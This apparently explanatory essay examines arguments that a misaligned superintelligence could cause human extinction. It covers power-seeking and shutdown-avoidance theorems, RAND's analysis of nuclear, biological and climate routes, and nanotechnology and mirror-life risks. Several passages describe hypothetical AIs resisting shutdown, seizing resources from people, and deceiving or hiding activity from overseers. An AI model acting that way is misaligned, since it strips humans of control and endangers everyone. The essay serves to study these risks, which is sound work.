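| The basic case | 90 | 100 | Take everything |
| People do work that adds 15 to the score | 105 | 100 | Leave people their share |
| Taking the last 10 units uses up 12 units in fighting | 90 | 88 | Leave people their share |
| There is a 20% chance that surviving people switch the AI off before it scores anything | 72 | 100 | Take everything |
| The AI cannot score more than 50 | 50 | 50 | Neither |

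In the second and third rows, the AI spares people because killing them would leave it worse off. Once it has robots that can do people's work, or weapons that greatly reduce its losses in a fight, its best plan is to take everything. Threats can also combine. If fighting uses up 12 units but there is also a 20% chance that survivors would switch the AI off, leaving people alone scores 72 and attacking them scores 88.

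The last row is different because the AI has no reason either to kill people or to spare them, so their survival depends on how it chooses between options it values equally. The example also doesn't cover an AI that gives people a small positive weight, which might be enough to change its choice because people need so little.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. Physical limits mean that, past a certain point, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

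Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in its objective. Its score would go up, so the state was not final. In the world of 100 units, the objective includes the units the AI uses but not the units people use, so the units people use fall to zero.

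This is not necessarily a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because the lowest possible value of an attribute might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the person's well-being falls without limit. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough for the loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

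They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they include only the first two in the system's objective because the others are harder to measure. The total value to the designers rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system keeps trading diversity and well-being for smaller and smaller gains in revenue and engagement. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

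The theorems assume that the robot optimises without limit, that its objective never changes, and that the attributes missing from the objective compete with those in it. The model would not fit an AI that stopped at "good enough" or one whose goal happened to require healthy people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore groups the theorems with work on limiting how hard a system optimises.

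Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two changes would help. The robot could keep every attribute missing from its objective at its current value, though this is hard when nobody has a list of them. Or people could update the objective regularly, provided the robot is efficient and does not change the world faster than they can react. The second remedy works only if the robot lets people make the updates, but Omohundro and Bostrom thought an advanced machine would have reason to prevent such changes.

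### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The other formal result, about survival and power, comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies agents in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

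They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

where V(*s*) is the total reward that the best policy can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward that the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front turns a total into something like an average per step.

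Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its average reward is 1/2. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average, and with nine states it would get 9/10. In this sense, an agent with more options has more power, whatever its goal turns out to be.

Turner and colleagues then proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. To define "most", they take a reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. For example, an agent might be able to end up in three states, one of which is being shut down, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. If there were 1,000 other states,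 shutdown would get the highest reward in only 1 in 1,001 assignments.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single "game over" state, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore does better by staying alive under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to Pac-Man's real scoring.

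Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see everything relevant, and that real AI systems rarely behave optimally. They only conjectured that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said that nobody yet had a formal understanding of when power-seeking would disempower other agents. In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement of optimal behaviour. They showed that similar tendencies appear in a broad class of decision procedures that can be directed at different outcomes by changing their settings.

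### Does an agent with unknown goals seek power?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks that instrumental convergence is mostly exaggerated. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices she is more likely to make than chance would suggest. He finds that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to luck, choices that preserve her current desires, and choices that give her more options later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

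Gallow argues, in part, that Bostrom moved too quickly from "this would be useful to have" to "an agent would try to get it". Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take a lot of time and probably fail. An agent can also achieve some goals better by doing very little. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay the milk.

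*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is probably the best reply, though it concedes a good deal. Like Gallow, Tarsney assumes a rational agent with random goals, and concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal to some degree. But in many situations, nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, a general with a small army and a banker with a large fortune each have some kinds of power that the other lacks. In such cases, instrumental convergence is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

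Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the extreme case, an agent that could bring about any outcome could always bring about its favourite, so no other position would be better for any goal. The general and the banker would both achieve their goals at least as well by ruling the world, if they could gain that power with little effort. This is the situation that matters for extinction, since a superintelligence that could kill everyone would presumably also have a good chance of taking control.

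Gallow's point about drawbacks still applies. In an online exchange, a reader suggested that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow answered that it matters whether the agent commits to one plan at the start or chooses afresh at each stage, and was not confident about what random desires would lead to in the reader's example. Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Decision theorists can say that an act promotes a goal if it raises the agent's expected score, but this works only for agents that behave as if they were maximising a score.

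The dispute matters less for the world of 100 units than it may seem, because the AI's goal there was not random. Its score rose with every unit it used. Extra resources would not help Gallow's milk-fetching agent reach its goal, and even Bostrom's 32-paperclip machine seeks more only if it gives up nothing to get them. The argument that an indifferent AI would cause extinction therefore needs either a goal that more resources would always serve, or people who stand in the way of a more limited goal. Whether AI developers would produce such goals depends on how they train their systems, so sampling goals at random cannot settle the question.

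### How much power, and at whose expense?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore seek some power.
- Many intelligent agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future in a catastrophic way.

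The first claim is nearly a truism and the second is plausible, but warnings about AI catastrophe depend on the third. Thorstad would like more money and hopes to be paid every month, but would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

This example is weaker than it looks as an objection to the argument about indifferent AI, because Thorstad refrains from robbery out of values that an indifferent machine lacks by definition. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, partly because they may care at least modestly about the people in those other countries. This too suggests that some powerful agents would not be indifferent, but it leaves open what an indifferent one would do. The examples do show that the tendency of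 powerful agents to seek power is not enough to predict a massacre. One also has to show that somebody would build a machine without any such restraint.

Thorstad's criticisms of the formal results are harder to answer. His paper's earlier title, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sums them up fairly well. Turner and colleagues proved a result about agents avoiding shutdown, but an agent can avoid shutdown without taking over the world. They also define "power" as just the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent whose goal is to save the whales also seeks power.

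A thought experiment called Dreamland challenges the method of counting states. Suppose an engineer replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland now offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem's reasoning implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is right, there is an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original conclusion about shutdown is also in doubt.

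Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their rewards. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have had the opposite values and robbed her. Because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour some crime. That doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out decent, because upbringing and learning do not shuffle values at random.

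Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that some of the shuffled reward functions may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but they thought rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking might still be hard to find. The best defence of their theorems is that they establish a default for when nobody knows anything about an agent's goals. In that case, it would be unwise to assume that the agent would accept shutdown. Anyone who knows something about how the agent learned its goals should use that information instead, and it could raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

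Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result does not depend on counting goals, so the criticism in Dreamland does not apply to it. Its weakness is that it assumes an objective that omits something important and does not show how likely such an omission is.

### One kind of intelligence or two?

Another objection is that the first and last premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, the broad ability that gave humans their dominance over other animals. But the claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal assumes instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find means to a given end.

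The two senses of intelligence differ if general intelligence includes the ability to think about one's goals. A machine with human-like general intelligence could consider whether making paperclips was worthwhile and might decide that it was not. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could not question its goal, but it is unclear why it would be able to outwit humanity. According to the objection, one of the premises fails in either case.

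Bostrom's definition suggests a reply, because he used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, and that seems to be enough for both premises. To defeat people, a machine would need to be better than they are at strategy, science and persuasion, which are all ways of achieving a goal. It might need to understand moral philosophy to predict what people will do, but it would not have to agree with any of it.

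Thinking about its goal would not necessarily lead the machine to drop it, either. The machine would judge whether making paperclips is worthwhile by how many paperclips result, and changing its goal would result in far fewer. Gallow's finding that agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires gives this reply some support, though Gallow is otherwise unsympathetic.

The reply shows that the premises are consistent, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. People, who have general intelligence, do revise what they care about. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. If the only practical way to build a machine with broad abilities also gives it loose and revisable goals, then a paperclip maximiser with a fixed goal may be possible in theory but unlikely to be built.

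### The origin test

If the argument works, it identifies a cause of extinction that is absent from war, terrorism and most accidents. A war needs governments willing to fight and a terrorist attack needs someone who wants to do harm, but in the world of 100 units nobody attacks anyone out of enmity. Yudkowsky and colleagues rejected the "robot rebellion" of science fiction, in which machines come to resent their low status, because they thought competition for resources was enough to cause extinction without resentment.

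Accidents are a closer comparison, since the people who build the machine do not intend the outcome. But most accidents involve a malfunction, such as a warning system reporting missiles that do not exist or a laboratory seal leaking. The AI in the example works properly, but its makers gave it the wrong goal, and it causes harm by pursuing that goal effectively. More reliable equipment reduces the risk of a false alarm or a leak, but a more reliable AI with the wrong goal would be more dangerous.

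A few other risks share some of these features. Burning fossil fuels warms the climate even though the people who burn them hate no one and their engines work properly. An escaped self-copying nanomachine would also consume living things without malice. Unlike the climate or a simple replicator, the AI would choose between plans, and it would give people's deaths no weight in choosing.

Indifference would not be the cause of every catastrophe involving a superintelligence. If a superintelligence killed everyone because a terrorist ordered it to, the cause would be terrorism, carried out with an unusually powerful weapon.

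## Could nuclear war, engineered disease or nanotechnology kill everyone?

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Some forecasting studies count a fall below 5,000 as extinction. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of people to do that, or all but one in every 1.6 million. Killing 99% would leave 82 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Even six disasters in a row, each killing 90% of the remaining people, would leave about 8,200.

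The last survivors would probably also be harder to kill than the first victims. People who live in cities, depend on imported food or meet many strangers would tend to die early in most disasters. Those left would more often live in remote places, be well supplied or be resistant to whatever was killing the others, so the death rate might be lower among the last few thousand people than among the first few billion.

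Public warnings often blur this difference. In October 2026 a commission of 37 experts set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of 17 threats to health. Either could "end humanity as we know it" by 2100, according to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026). But the commission compared threats by the years of healthy life that would be lost, and by that measure killing 99% of people is almost as bad as killing everyone.

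### Nuclear war

In a nuclear war, smoke is a greater danger than the explosions. If 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the nuclear-armed countries and their allies, they would directly kill about 360 million people, less than 5% of the world's population.

Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops fail or do not ripen before the frost. Scientists named this effect "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

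The estimate of over five billion deaths that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites comes from a 2022 study by a team led from Rutgers University. The team simulated the climate effects of six different amounts of soot, then fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into models of fisheries and of four crops: maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that countries would stop trading food. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on its own production by the end of the second year.

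| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons used | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last row represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In that war, the air over farmland cools by almost 15°C at the worst point, and calories from the main crops fall by about 90% three to four years later.

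The team used population figures from 2010, when the countries it studied had 6.7 billion people. If 5.3 billion of them had no food, there was enough for about 1.4 billion. That is a better estimate of survivors than subtracting the deaths from today's population, which gives three billion, because a ruined harvest feeds the same number of people however many were alive before the war. The lower estimate is still about 270,000 times the threshold of 5,000.

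These figures assume that half of the grain fed to livestock goes to people instead, which gives fewer deaths than the team's other no-trade scenarios. The model leaves out helpful measures such as greenhouses, hardier crops, and foods like seaweed and mushrooms that need little or no sunlight. It also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination, and extra ultraviolet light from ozone damage. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people in the worst case, but wheat in Australia holds up fairly well, and New Zealand suffers less than most places. Both would probably face many refugees.

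Researchers disagree about whether the soot would rise high enough. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared two groups that used the same climate model to study the same war, in which each side explodes fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, put 5 million tonnes of soot into the model at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres and found the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years. Reisner and colleagues (2018), from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed low enough for rain to remove, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

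When the Los Alamos group started its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot high in the air, it got results similar to the earlier ones. So the two groups disagree mostly about the fires rather than how the climate would respond to soot. Mills and colleagues assumed a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one column of hot air that carries smoke upward. The Los Alamos group based its estimate of the available fuel on a suburb of Atlanta, partly because Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target.

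Critics led by Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers, calculated that the suburb had far too little fuel for a firestorm. A firestorm needs about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and they estimated that the area around the explosion had 0.14. They also objected that the simulated air was too dry and stable, and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, whereas the great fires of the Second World War burned for hours. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists ran new simulations with much more fuel, and accepted that the heat released as clouds form in the smoke needed more study. A comment on *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Los Alamos looked only at weapons with the power of early fission bombs. Many American and Russian warheads are several times more powerful, so the result may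 not apply to a larger war.

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains no modelling of its own and no estimate of deaths. It proposes four scenarios for future modellers to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest uses fewer than half the warheads in the Rutgers team's worst case. According to the report, a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. It finds that uncertainty builds up at every step from explosion to famine, and is greatest for the fires and for how people and their economies would respond.

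Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting the case for nuclear weapons, though one could equally suspect some of their opponents of wanting to strengthen the case for disarmament. Neither motive would be evidence about how high smoke rises. A United Nations panel should publish its own assessment in 2027. It was still at work in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

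Billions of lives could depend on which side is right, but the dispute matters much less for whether nuclear war could cause extinction. If the Los Alamos team is right, a regional war would be terrible mainly for the region. If the Rutgers team is right about a war between the great powers, most people alive would starve, but over a billion would not.

Nobody has tested any of these models on a real nuclear war, which is the best reason for caution. Estimates of the death toll range from zero to everyone on Earth, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Brian Toon, who helped develop the theory. Toon compares the effect of the smoke to the more extreme darkening after the Chicxulub asteroid impact, which wiped out about 75% of known species. However, the National Academies' committee noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once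 the smoke is thick enough.

### Engineered disease

As a disease spreads, fewer people are left who can catch it, so each case causes fewer new ones. Once each case causes less than one new case on average, the outbreak shrinks. In the simplest textbook model, if each early case infects two other people, the outbreak ends after infecting about 80% of the population. If the disease killed half of the people it infected, about 60% of the population would survive.

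The textbook model leaves out changes in behaviour, because it assumes that everyone mixes evenly and carries on as normal. People stay at home, shut schools and close borders during an epidemic, and they do more of this when the disease is more frightening. Very sick people also meet fewer others. In the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, American Samoa kept ships' passengers out and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population.

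People differ in their genes, general health and past illnesses, so even a very dangerous infection usually spares some of them. To cause extinction, a disease would have to kill almost everyone it infected and infect almost everyone, including people on remote islands, at polar stations and in groups that avoid outsiders. An outbreak can easily die out before it reaches them. Disease has driven some frog species extinct, but many of these lived in small areas, whereas people live on every continent.

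These limits are weaker for an engineered disease than for a natural one. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might try to get round them, or might attack more than once. The limits are therefore good reasons to expect survivors from a single outbreak, but they do not rule out a biological attack that causes extinction.

Most of these limits would not apply to "mirror life", a biological danger. According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, 38 scientists warned about it in December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms.

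Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If so, mirror bacteria could build up in soil and water and infect many kinds of animals and plants. An isolated village has a good chance of escaping an ordinary pandemic, which depends on contact between people. Isolation would help much less against bacteria that lived in the environment and could also destroy the village's crops.

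Mirror life does not exist yet, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to make it in ten to thirty years. A mirror bacterium might grow poorly outside a laboratory, because much of the available food would have the wrong handedness. If it failed to thrive, it would be harmless, but the scientists who gave the warning did not want anyone to test this experimentally.

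Some people want governments to ban or heavily restrict research on mirror life, as Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* Few openly support building a mirror organism, and the synthetic biologist John Glass told the journal *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea. But it is hard to decide which research to restrict, as Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, because individual mirror molecules may lead to better medicines and the chemists who make them are not trying to build a living cell.

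### Nanotechnology

Bostrom listed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology separately from the accident, grey goo. Engineers have examined the accident more closely.

Self-copying machines could in principle multiply extremely fast, because each new machine would make more. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* ("ecophagy" means eating the environment), Freitas (2000) considered what would slow them down: how fast they could travel, which chemical elements they would need, how living things would resist them, and above all how much energy they would use. He estimated that taking apart living matter and rebuilding it as machinery would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram, nearly all of which would end up as heat.

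The Earth has very roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, not counting water. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting all of it would release about 10²³ joules. Freitas calculated that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to convert it all. Over 20 months, 10²³ joules comes to nearly 4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which is about the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the machines finished in a week, they would release more than 300 watts per square metre, which is more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

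Faster machines would therefore be hotter and easier to notice. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect any of the outbreaks he studied early enough for people to respond. The heat would not necessarily stop the machines, so his reassurance depends on people having both the sensors to detect them and a way to stop them.

Subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list were arguing about this within weeks. Yudkowsky agreed with another subscriber, Hal Finney, that a worldwide defence would be one of the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that by the time it was ready grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over". Robert Bradbury replied that existing sensors could find very small hot spots, and that governments could point infrared telescopes at the Earth if they suspected anything. On another list, Peter McCluskey questioned whether the heat would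 force the machines to run hotter and so slow their spread.

Bradbury had a good answer about detection but not about defence. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, still thought countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop. They opposed a ban on molecular nanotechnology because they expected it to fail and to hinder responsible groups working on defences more than anyone else.

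Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004) that nobody would need to build a machine that could replicate out of control. They proposed a small factory with tiny tools fixed in place inside it. The factory could make many products, including parts for another factory, but it would need refined chemicals, power and instructions from outside, so it could not operate on its own in nature.

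Such a factory could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. Drexler (2004) summed up the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. Manufacturers would therefore have commercial reasons to choose the safe design, which is more reassuring than relying on them to be careful. Phoenix and Drexler admitted that someone could build a dangerous replicator on purpose, although it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to. They were more worried about an arms race in other weapons made with nanotechnology.

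Their argument deals well with the accident but not with deliberate misuse, which Bostrom had ranked higher, so researchers have not refuted the nanotechnology risk as a whole. Even so, people who study extinction now give it much less attention. In 2022, the organisers of a large forecasting tournament asked separate questions about extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered disease, but none about nanotechnology.

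The simplest explanation is that almost forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built anything close to Drexler's assembler, while AI and biotechnology have produced new evidence every year. The word "nanotechnology" has also changed its meaning. According to notes that Open Philanthropy (2015) published from a conversation with Drexler, it often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* gives carbon nanotubes as one example. Much successful research called nanotechnology has therefore not brought grey goo any closer.

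### What could finish off the survivors?

A catastrophe that left millions alive could still lead to extinction if something later killed the survivors. After a nuclear war, the most obvious threat is hunger. The cold would be worst in the first few years and last about a decade, so survivors would have to get through several bad harvests in a row. Damage to the ozone layer would make this harder. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports modelling in which a relatively small war in the tropics damages the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

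Famine tends to slow as it kills, though, because fewer people share the remaining food. A harvest 90% below normal could still feed several hundred million people if they were in the right places. Famine would kill everyone only if harvests failed almost completely everywhere, for longer than any group's stores lasted, and fishing and foraging failed too.

A pandemic, by contrast, would leave farms, warehouses and power stations undamaged, and survivors would have more stored food per person, but many of the people who knew how to run them would be dead. Modern systems depend heavily on each other. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, warns that even a limited nuclear war could cause water and power failures far from the fighting. A severe enough pandemic might cause similar failures by keeping workers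 away.

The collapse of civilisation would kill many people who depend on it, such as patients who need insulin and city dwellers with no way to get food, but it would not by itself kill everyone. Humans lived without electricity or governments for most of their history, and their population reached several million before anyone farmed. Some herders, fishers and subsistence farmers still depend very little on distant supplies.

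A second disaster is harder to rule out. Hungry and displaced people catch diseases more easily, a war could damage laboratories that store dangerous microbes, and the survivors of one nuclear war might still have enough weapons for another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example of survivors who never rebuild shows how a long period of weakness could matter. But to kill everyone, the second disaster would have to reach scattered groups that had less contact with each other than people do now.

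The survivors' main advantage is that their population could grow. If 5,000 people in one place increased by 1% a year, they would number eight billion in a little over 1,400 years. Far fewer might be enough. The first Polynesian settlers of New Zealand probably numbered a few hundred, and they had about 100,000 descendants there when Europeans arrived. Survivors of a modern catastrophe would also inherit books, domesticated crops and animals, and large amounts of refined metal. But earlier generations have used up much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so a second industrial revolution might be slower than the first. A slow recovery would not itself be extinction, but it would leave more time for a second disaster to happen before the population had recovered.

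Recovery also depends on the original danger going away. Soot from a nuclear war falls out of the sky within about ten years, and an ordinary outbreak ends when it runs out of people to infect. But mirror bacteria might stay in the soil indefinitely if they could thrive in the wild, and so might self-copying machines that fed on living things. People who sheltered from mirror bacteria for ten years might come out to find them more widespread than before.

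## Does a superintelligence have its own means of causing extinction?

In most published accounts, a superintelligence kills people with something already considered an extinction risk. In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, it uses molecular nanotechnology. He guessed that a machine might acquire this within about a week of becoming able to work out how proteins fold. If the machine thought a million times faster than a person, it could do more than 19,000 years of human thinking in that week. With nanotechnology, it would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange matter directly.

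Seventeen years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares described nearly the same ending in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's scenario, an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories, and releases self-copying nanomachines that consume the Earth's surface within hours or days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote in a review of the same title that he suspected they had overlooked some practical bottlenecks at this stage of the scenario.

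Heat is one candidate. On Freitas's figures, machines that converted the planet's living matter in a single day would release about nine times as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in that time, and they would have to keep working in the heat. A cleverer designer might waste less energy but could not avoid the problem altogether, except by accepting a slower spread. (People would not survive the heat either, so this bottleneck is not much comfort.)

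Other accounts rely on disease. In *Transcript*, a follow-up session with the podcast Bankless, a questioner pointed out that the AI in Yudkowsky's doomsday scenario needed people to make its virus, and called this a huge hole in the argument. Yudkowsky asked listeners to imagine a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. He thought plenty of people would help the copies, but that human hands are so slow that the copies would soon want to build a physical presence of their own.

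News coverage has followed the same pattern. In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that AI might destroy humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided experts' worries into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. The means of harm it gave as examples were biological, chemical and other weapons.

These accounts do poorly on the means test, but this would not trouble Yudkowsky much. He chose nanotechnology as an example of "rapid infrastructure", meaning any way for the machine to act on the physical world on a large scale and at its own speed. He allowed that the machine might think of a better one. On his account, a superintelligence is more dangerous than a terrorist, even if both used the same weapon, because it could act faster and better.

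### RAND's three hazards

In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, examined whether AI could cause human extinction by any known means. They wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and Michael Vermeer also described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

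*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, examines nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. The researchers judged nuclear war the least likely of the three to kill everyone. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not target everybody or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to overcome these limits.

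The researchers were less certain about disease. They could not rule out that it would cause extinction, but they could not tell whether this was likely. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, though the researchers thought engineered pathogens could probably kill an even larger share. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. An AI would have to find a way to reach them while the people who normally kept its power supply running were dead or dying.

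Of the hazards the team studied, heating the climate came closest to refuting its hypothesis. The team did not think carbon dioxide would make the whole planet uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a quantity weighing less than the plastic people make each year would leave humanity nowhere to live. The full study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, called this "a true extinction threat" and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledged that it was unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

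The team also considered the hazards in combination. A less lethal disease could still lead to extinction if something else killed the survivors, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

In every scenario, the researchers thought, an AI would need four things, and its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- an objective of causing human extinction
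- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. The second and fourth depend largely on robots. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raised the possibility that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it expected robots to do more good than harm in most settings.

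RAND's first requirement, that the AI have the objective of causing extinction, seems to contradict the argument from indifference, in which an AI can kill everyone without that objective. Part of the conflict is only verbal, because an AI that kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off would meet the requirement and still be indifferent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also allow for a stranger case, in which an actor tries to reach every person for some other purpose and accidentally kills them all.

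The disagreement is about deaths that no actor intends, even as a means to another goal. The RAND team thought extinction was implausible unless an actor intentionally sought it. In the heating scenario, they reasoned that producing enough gas would require hiding it from human observers, which would take deliberate effort. This argument holds only while people can stop what they discover. An AI that had already taken control would not need to hide the gases and could release them as factory waste.

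### Would a better planner find another way?

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It argued that the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves, so their failure to find a good plan was weak evidence that none existed.

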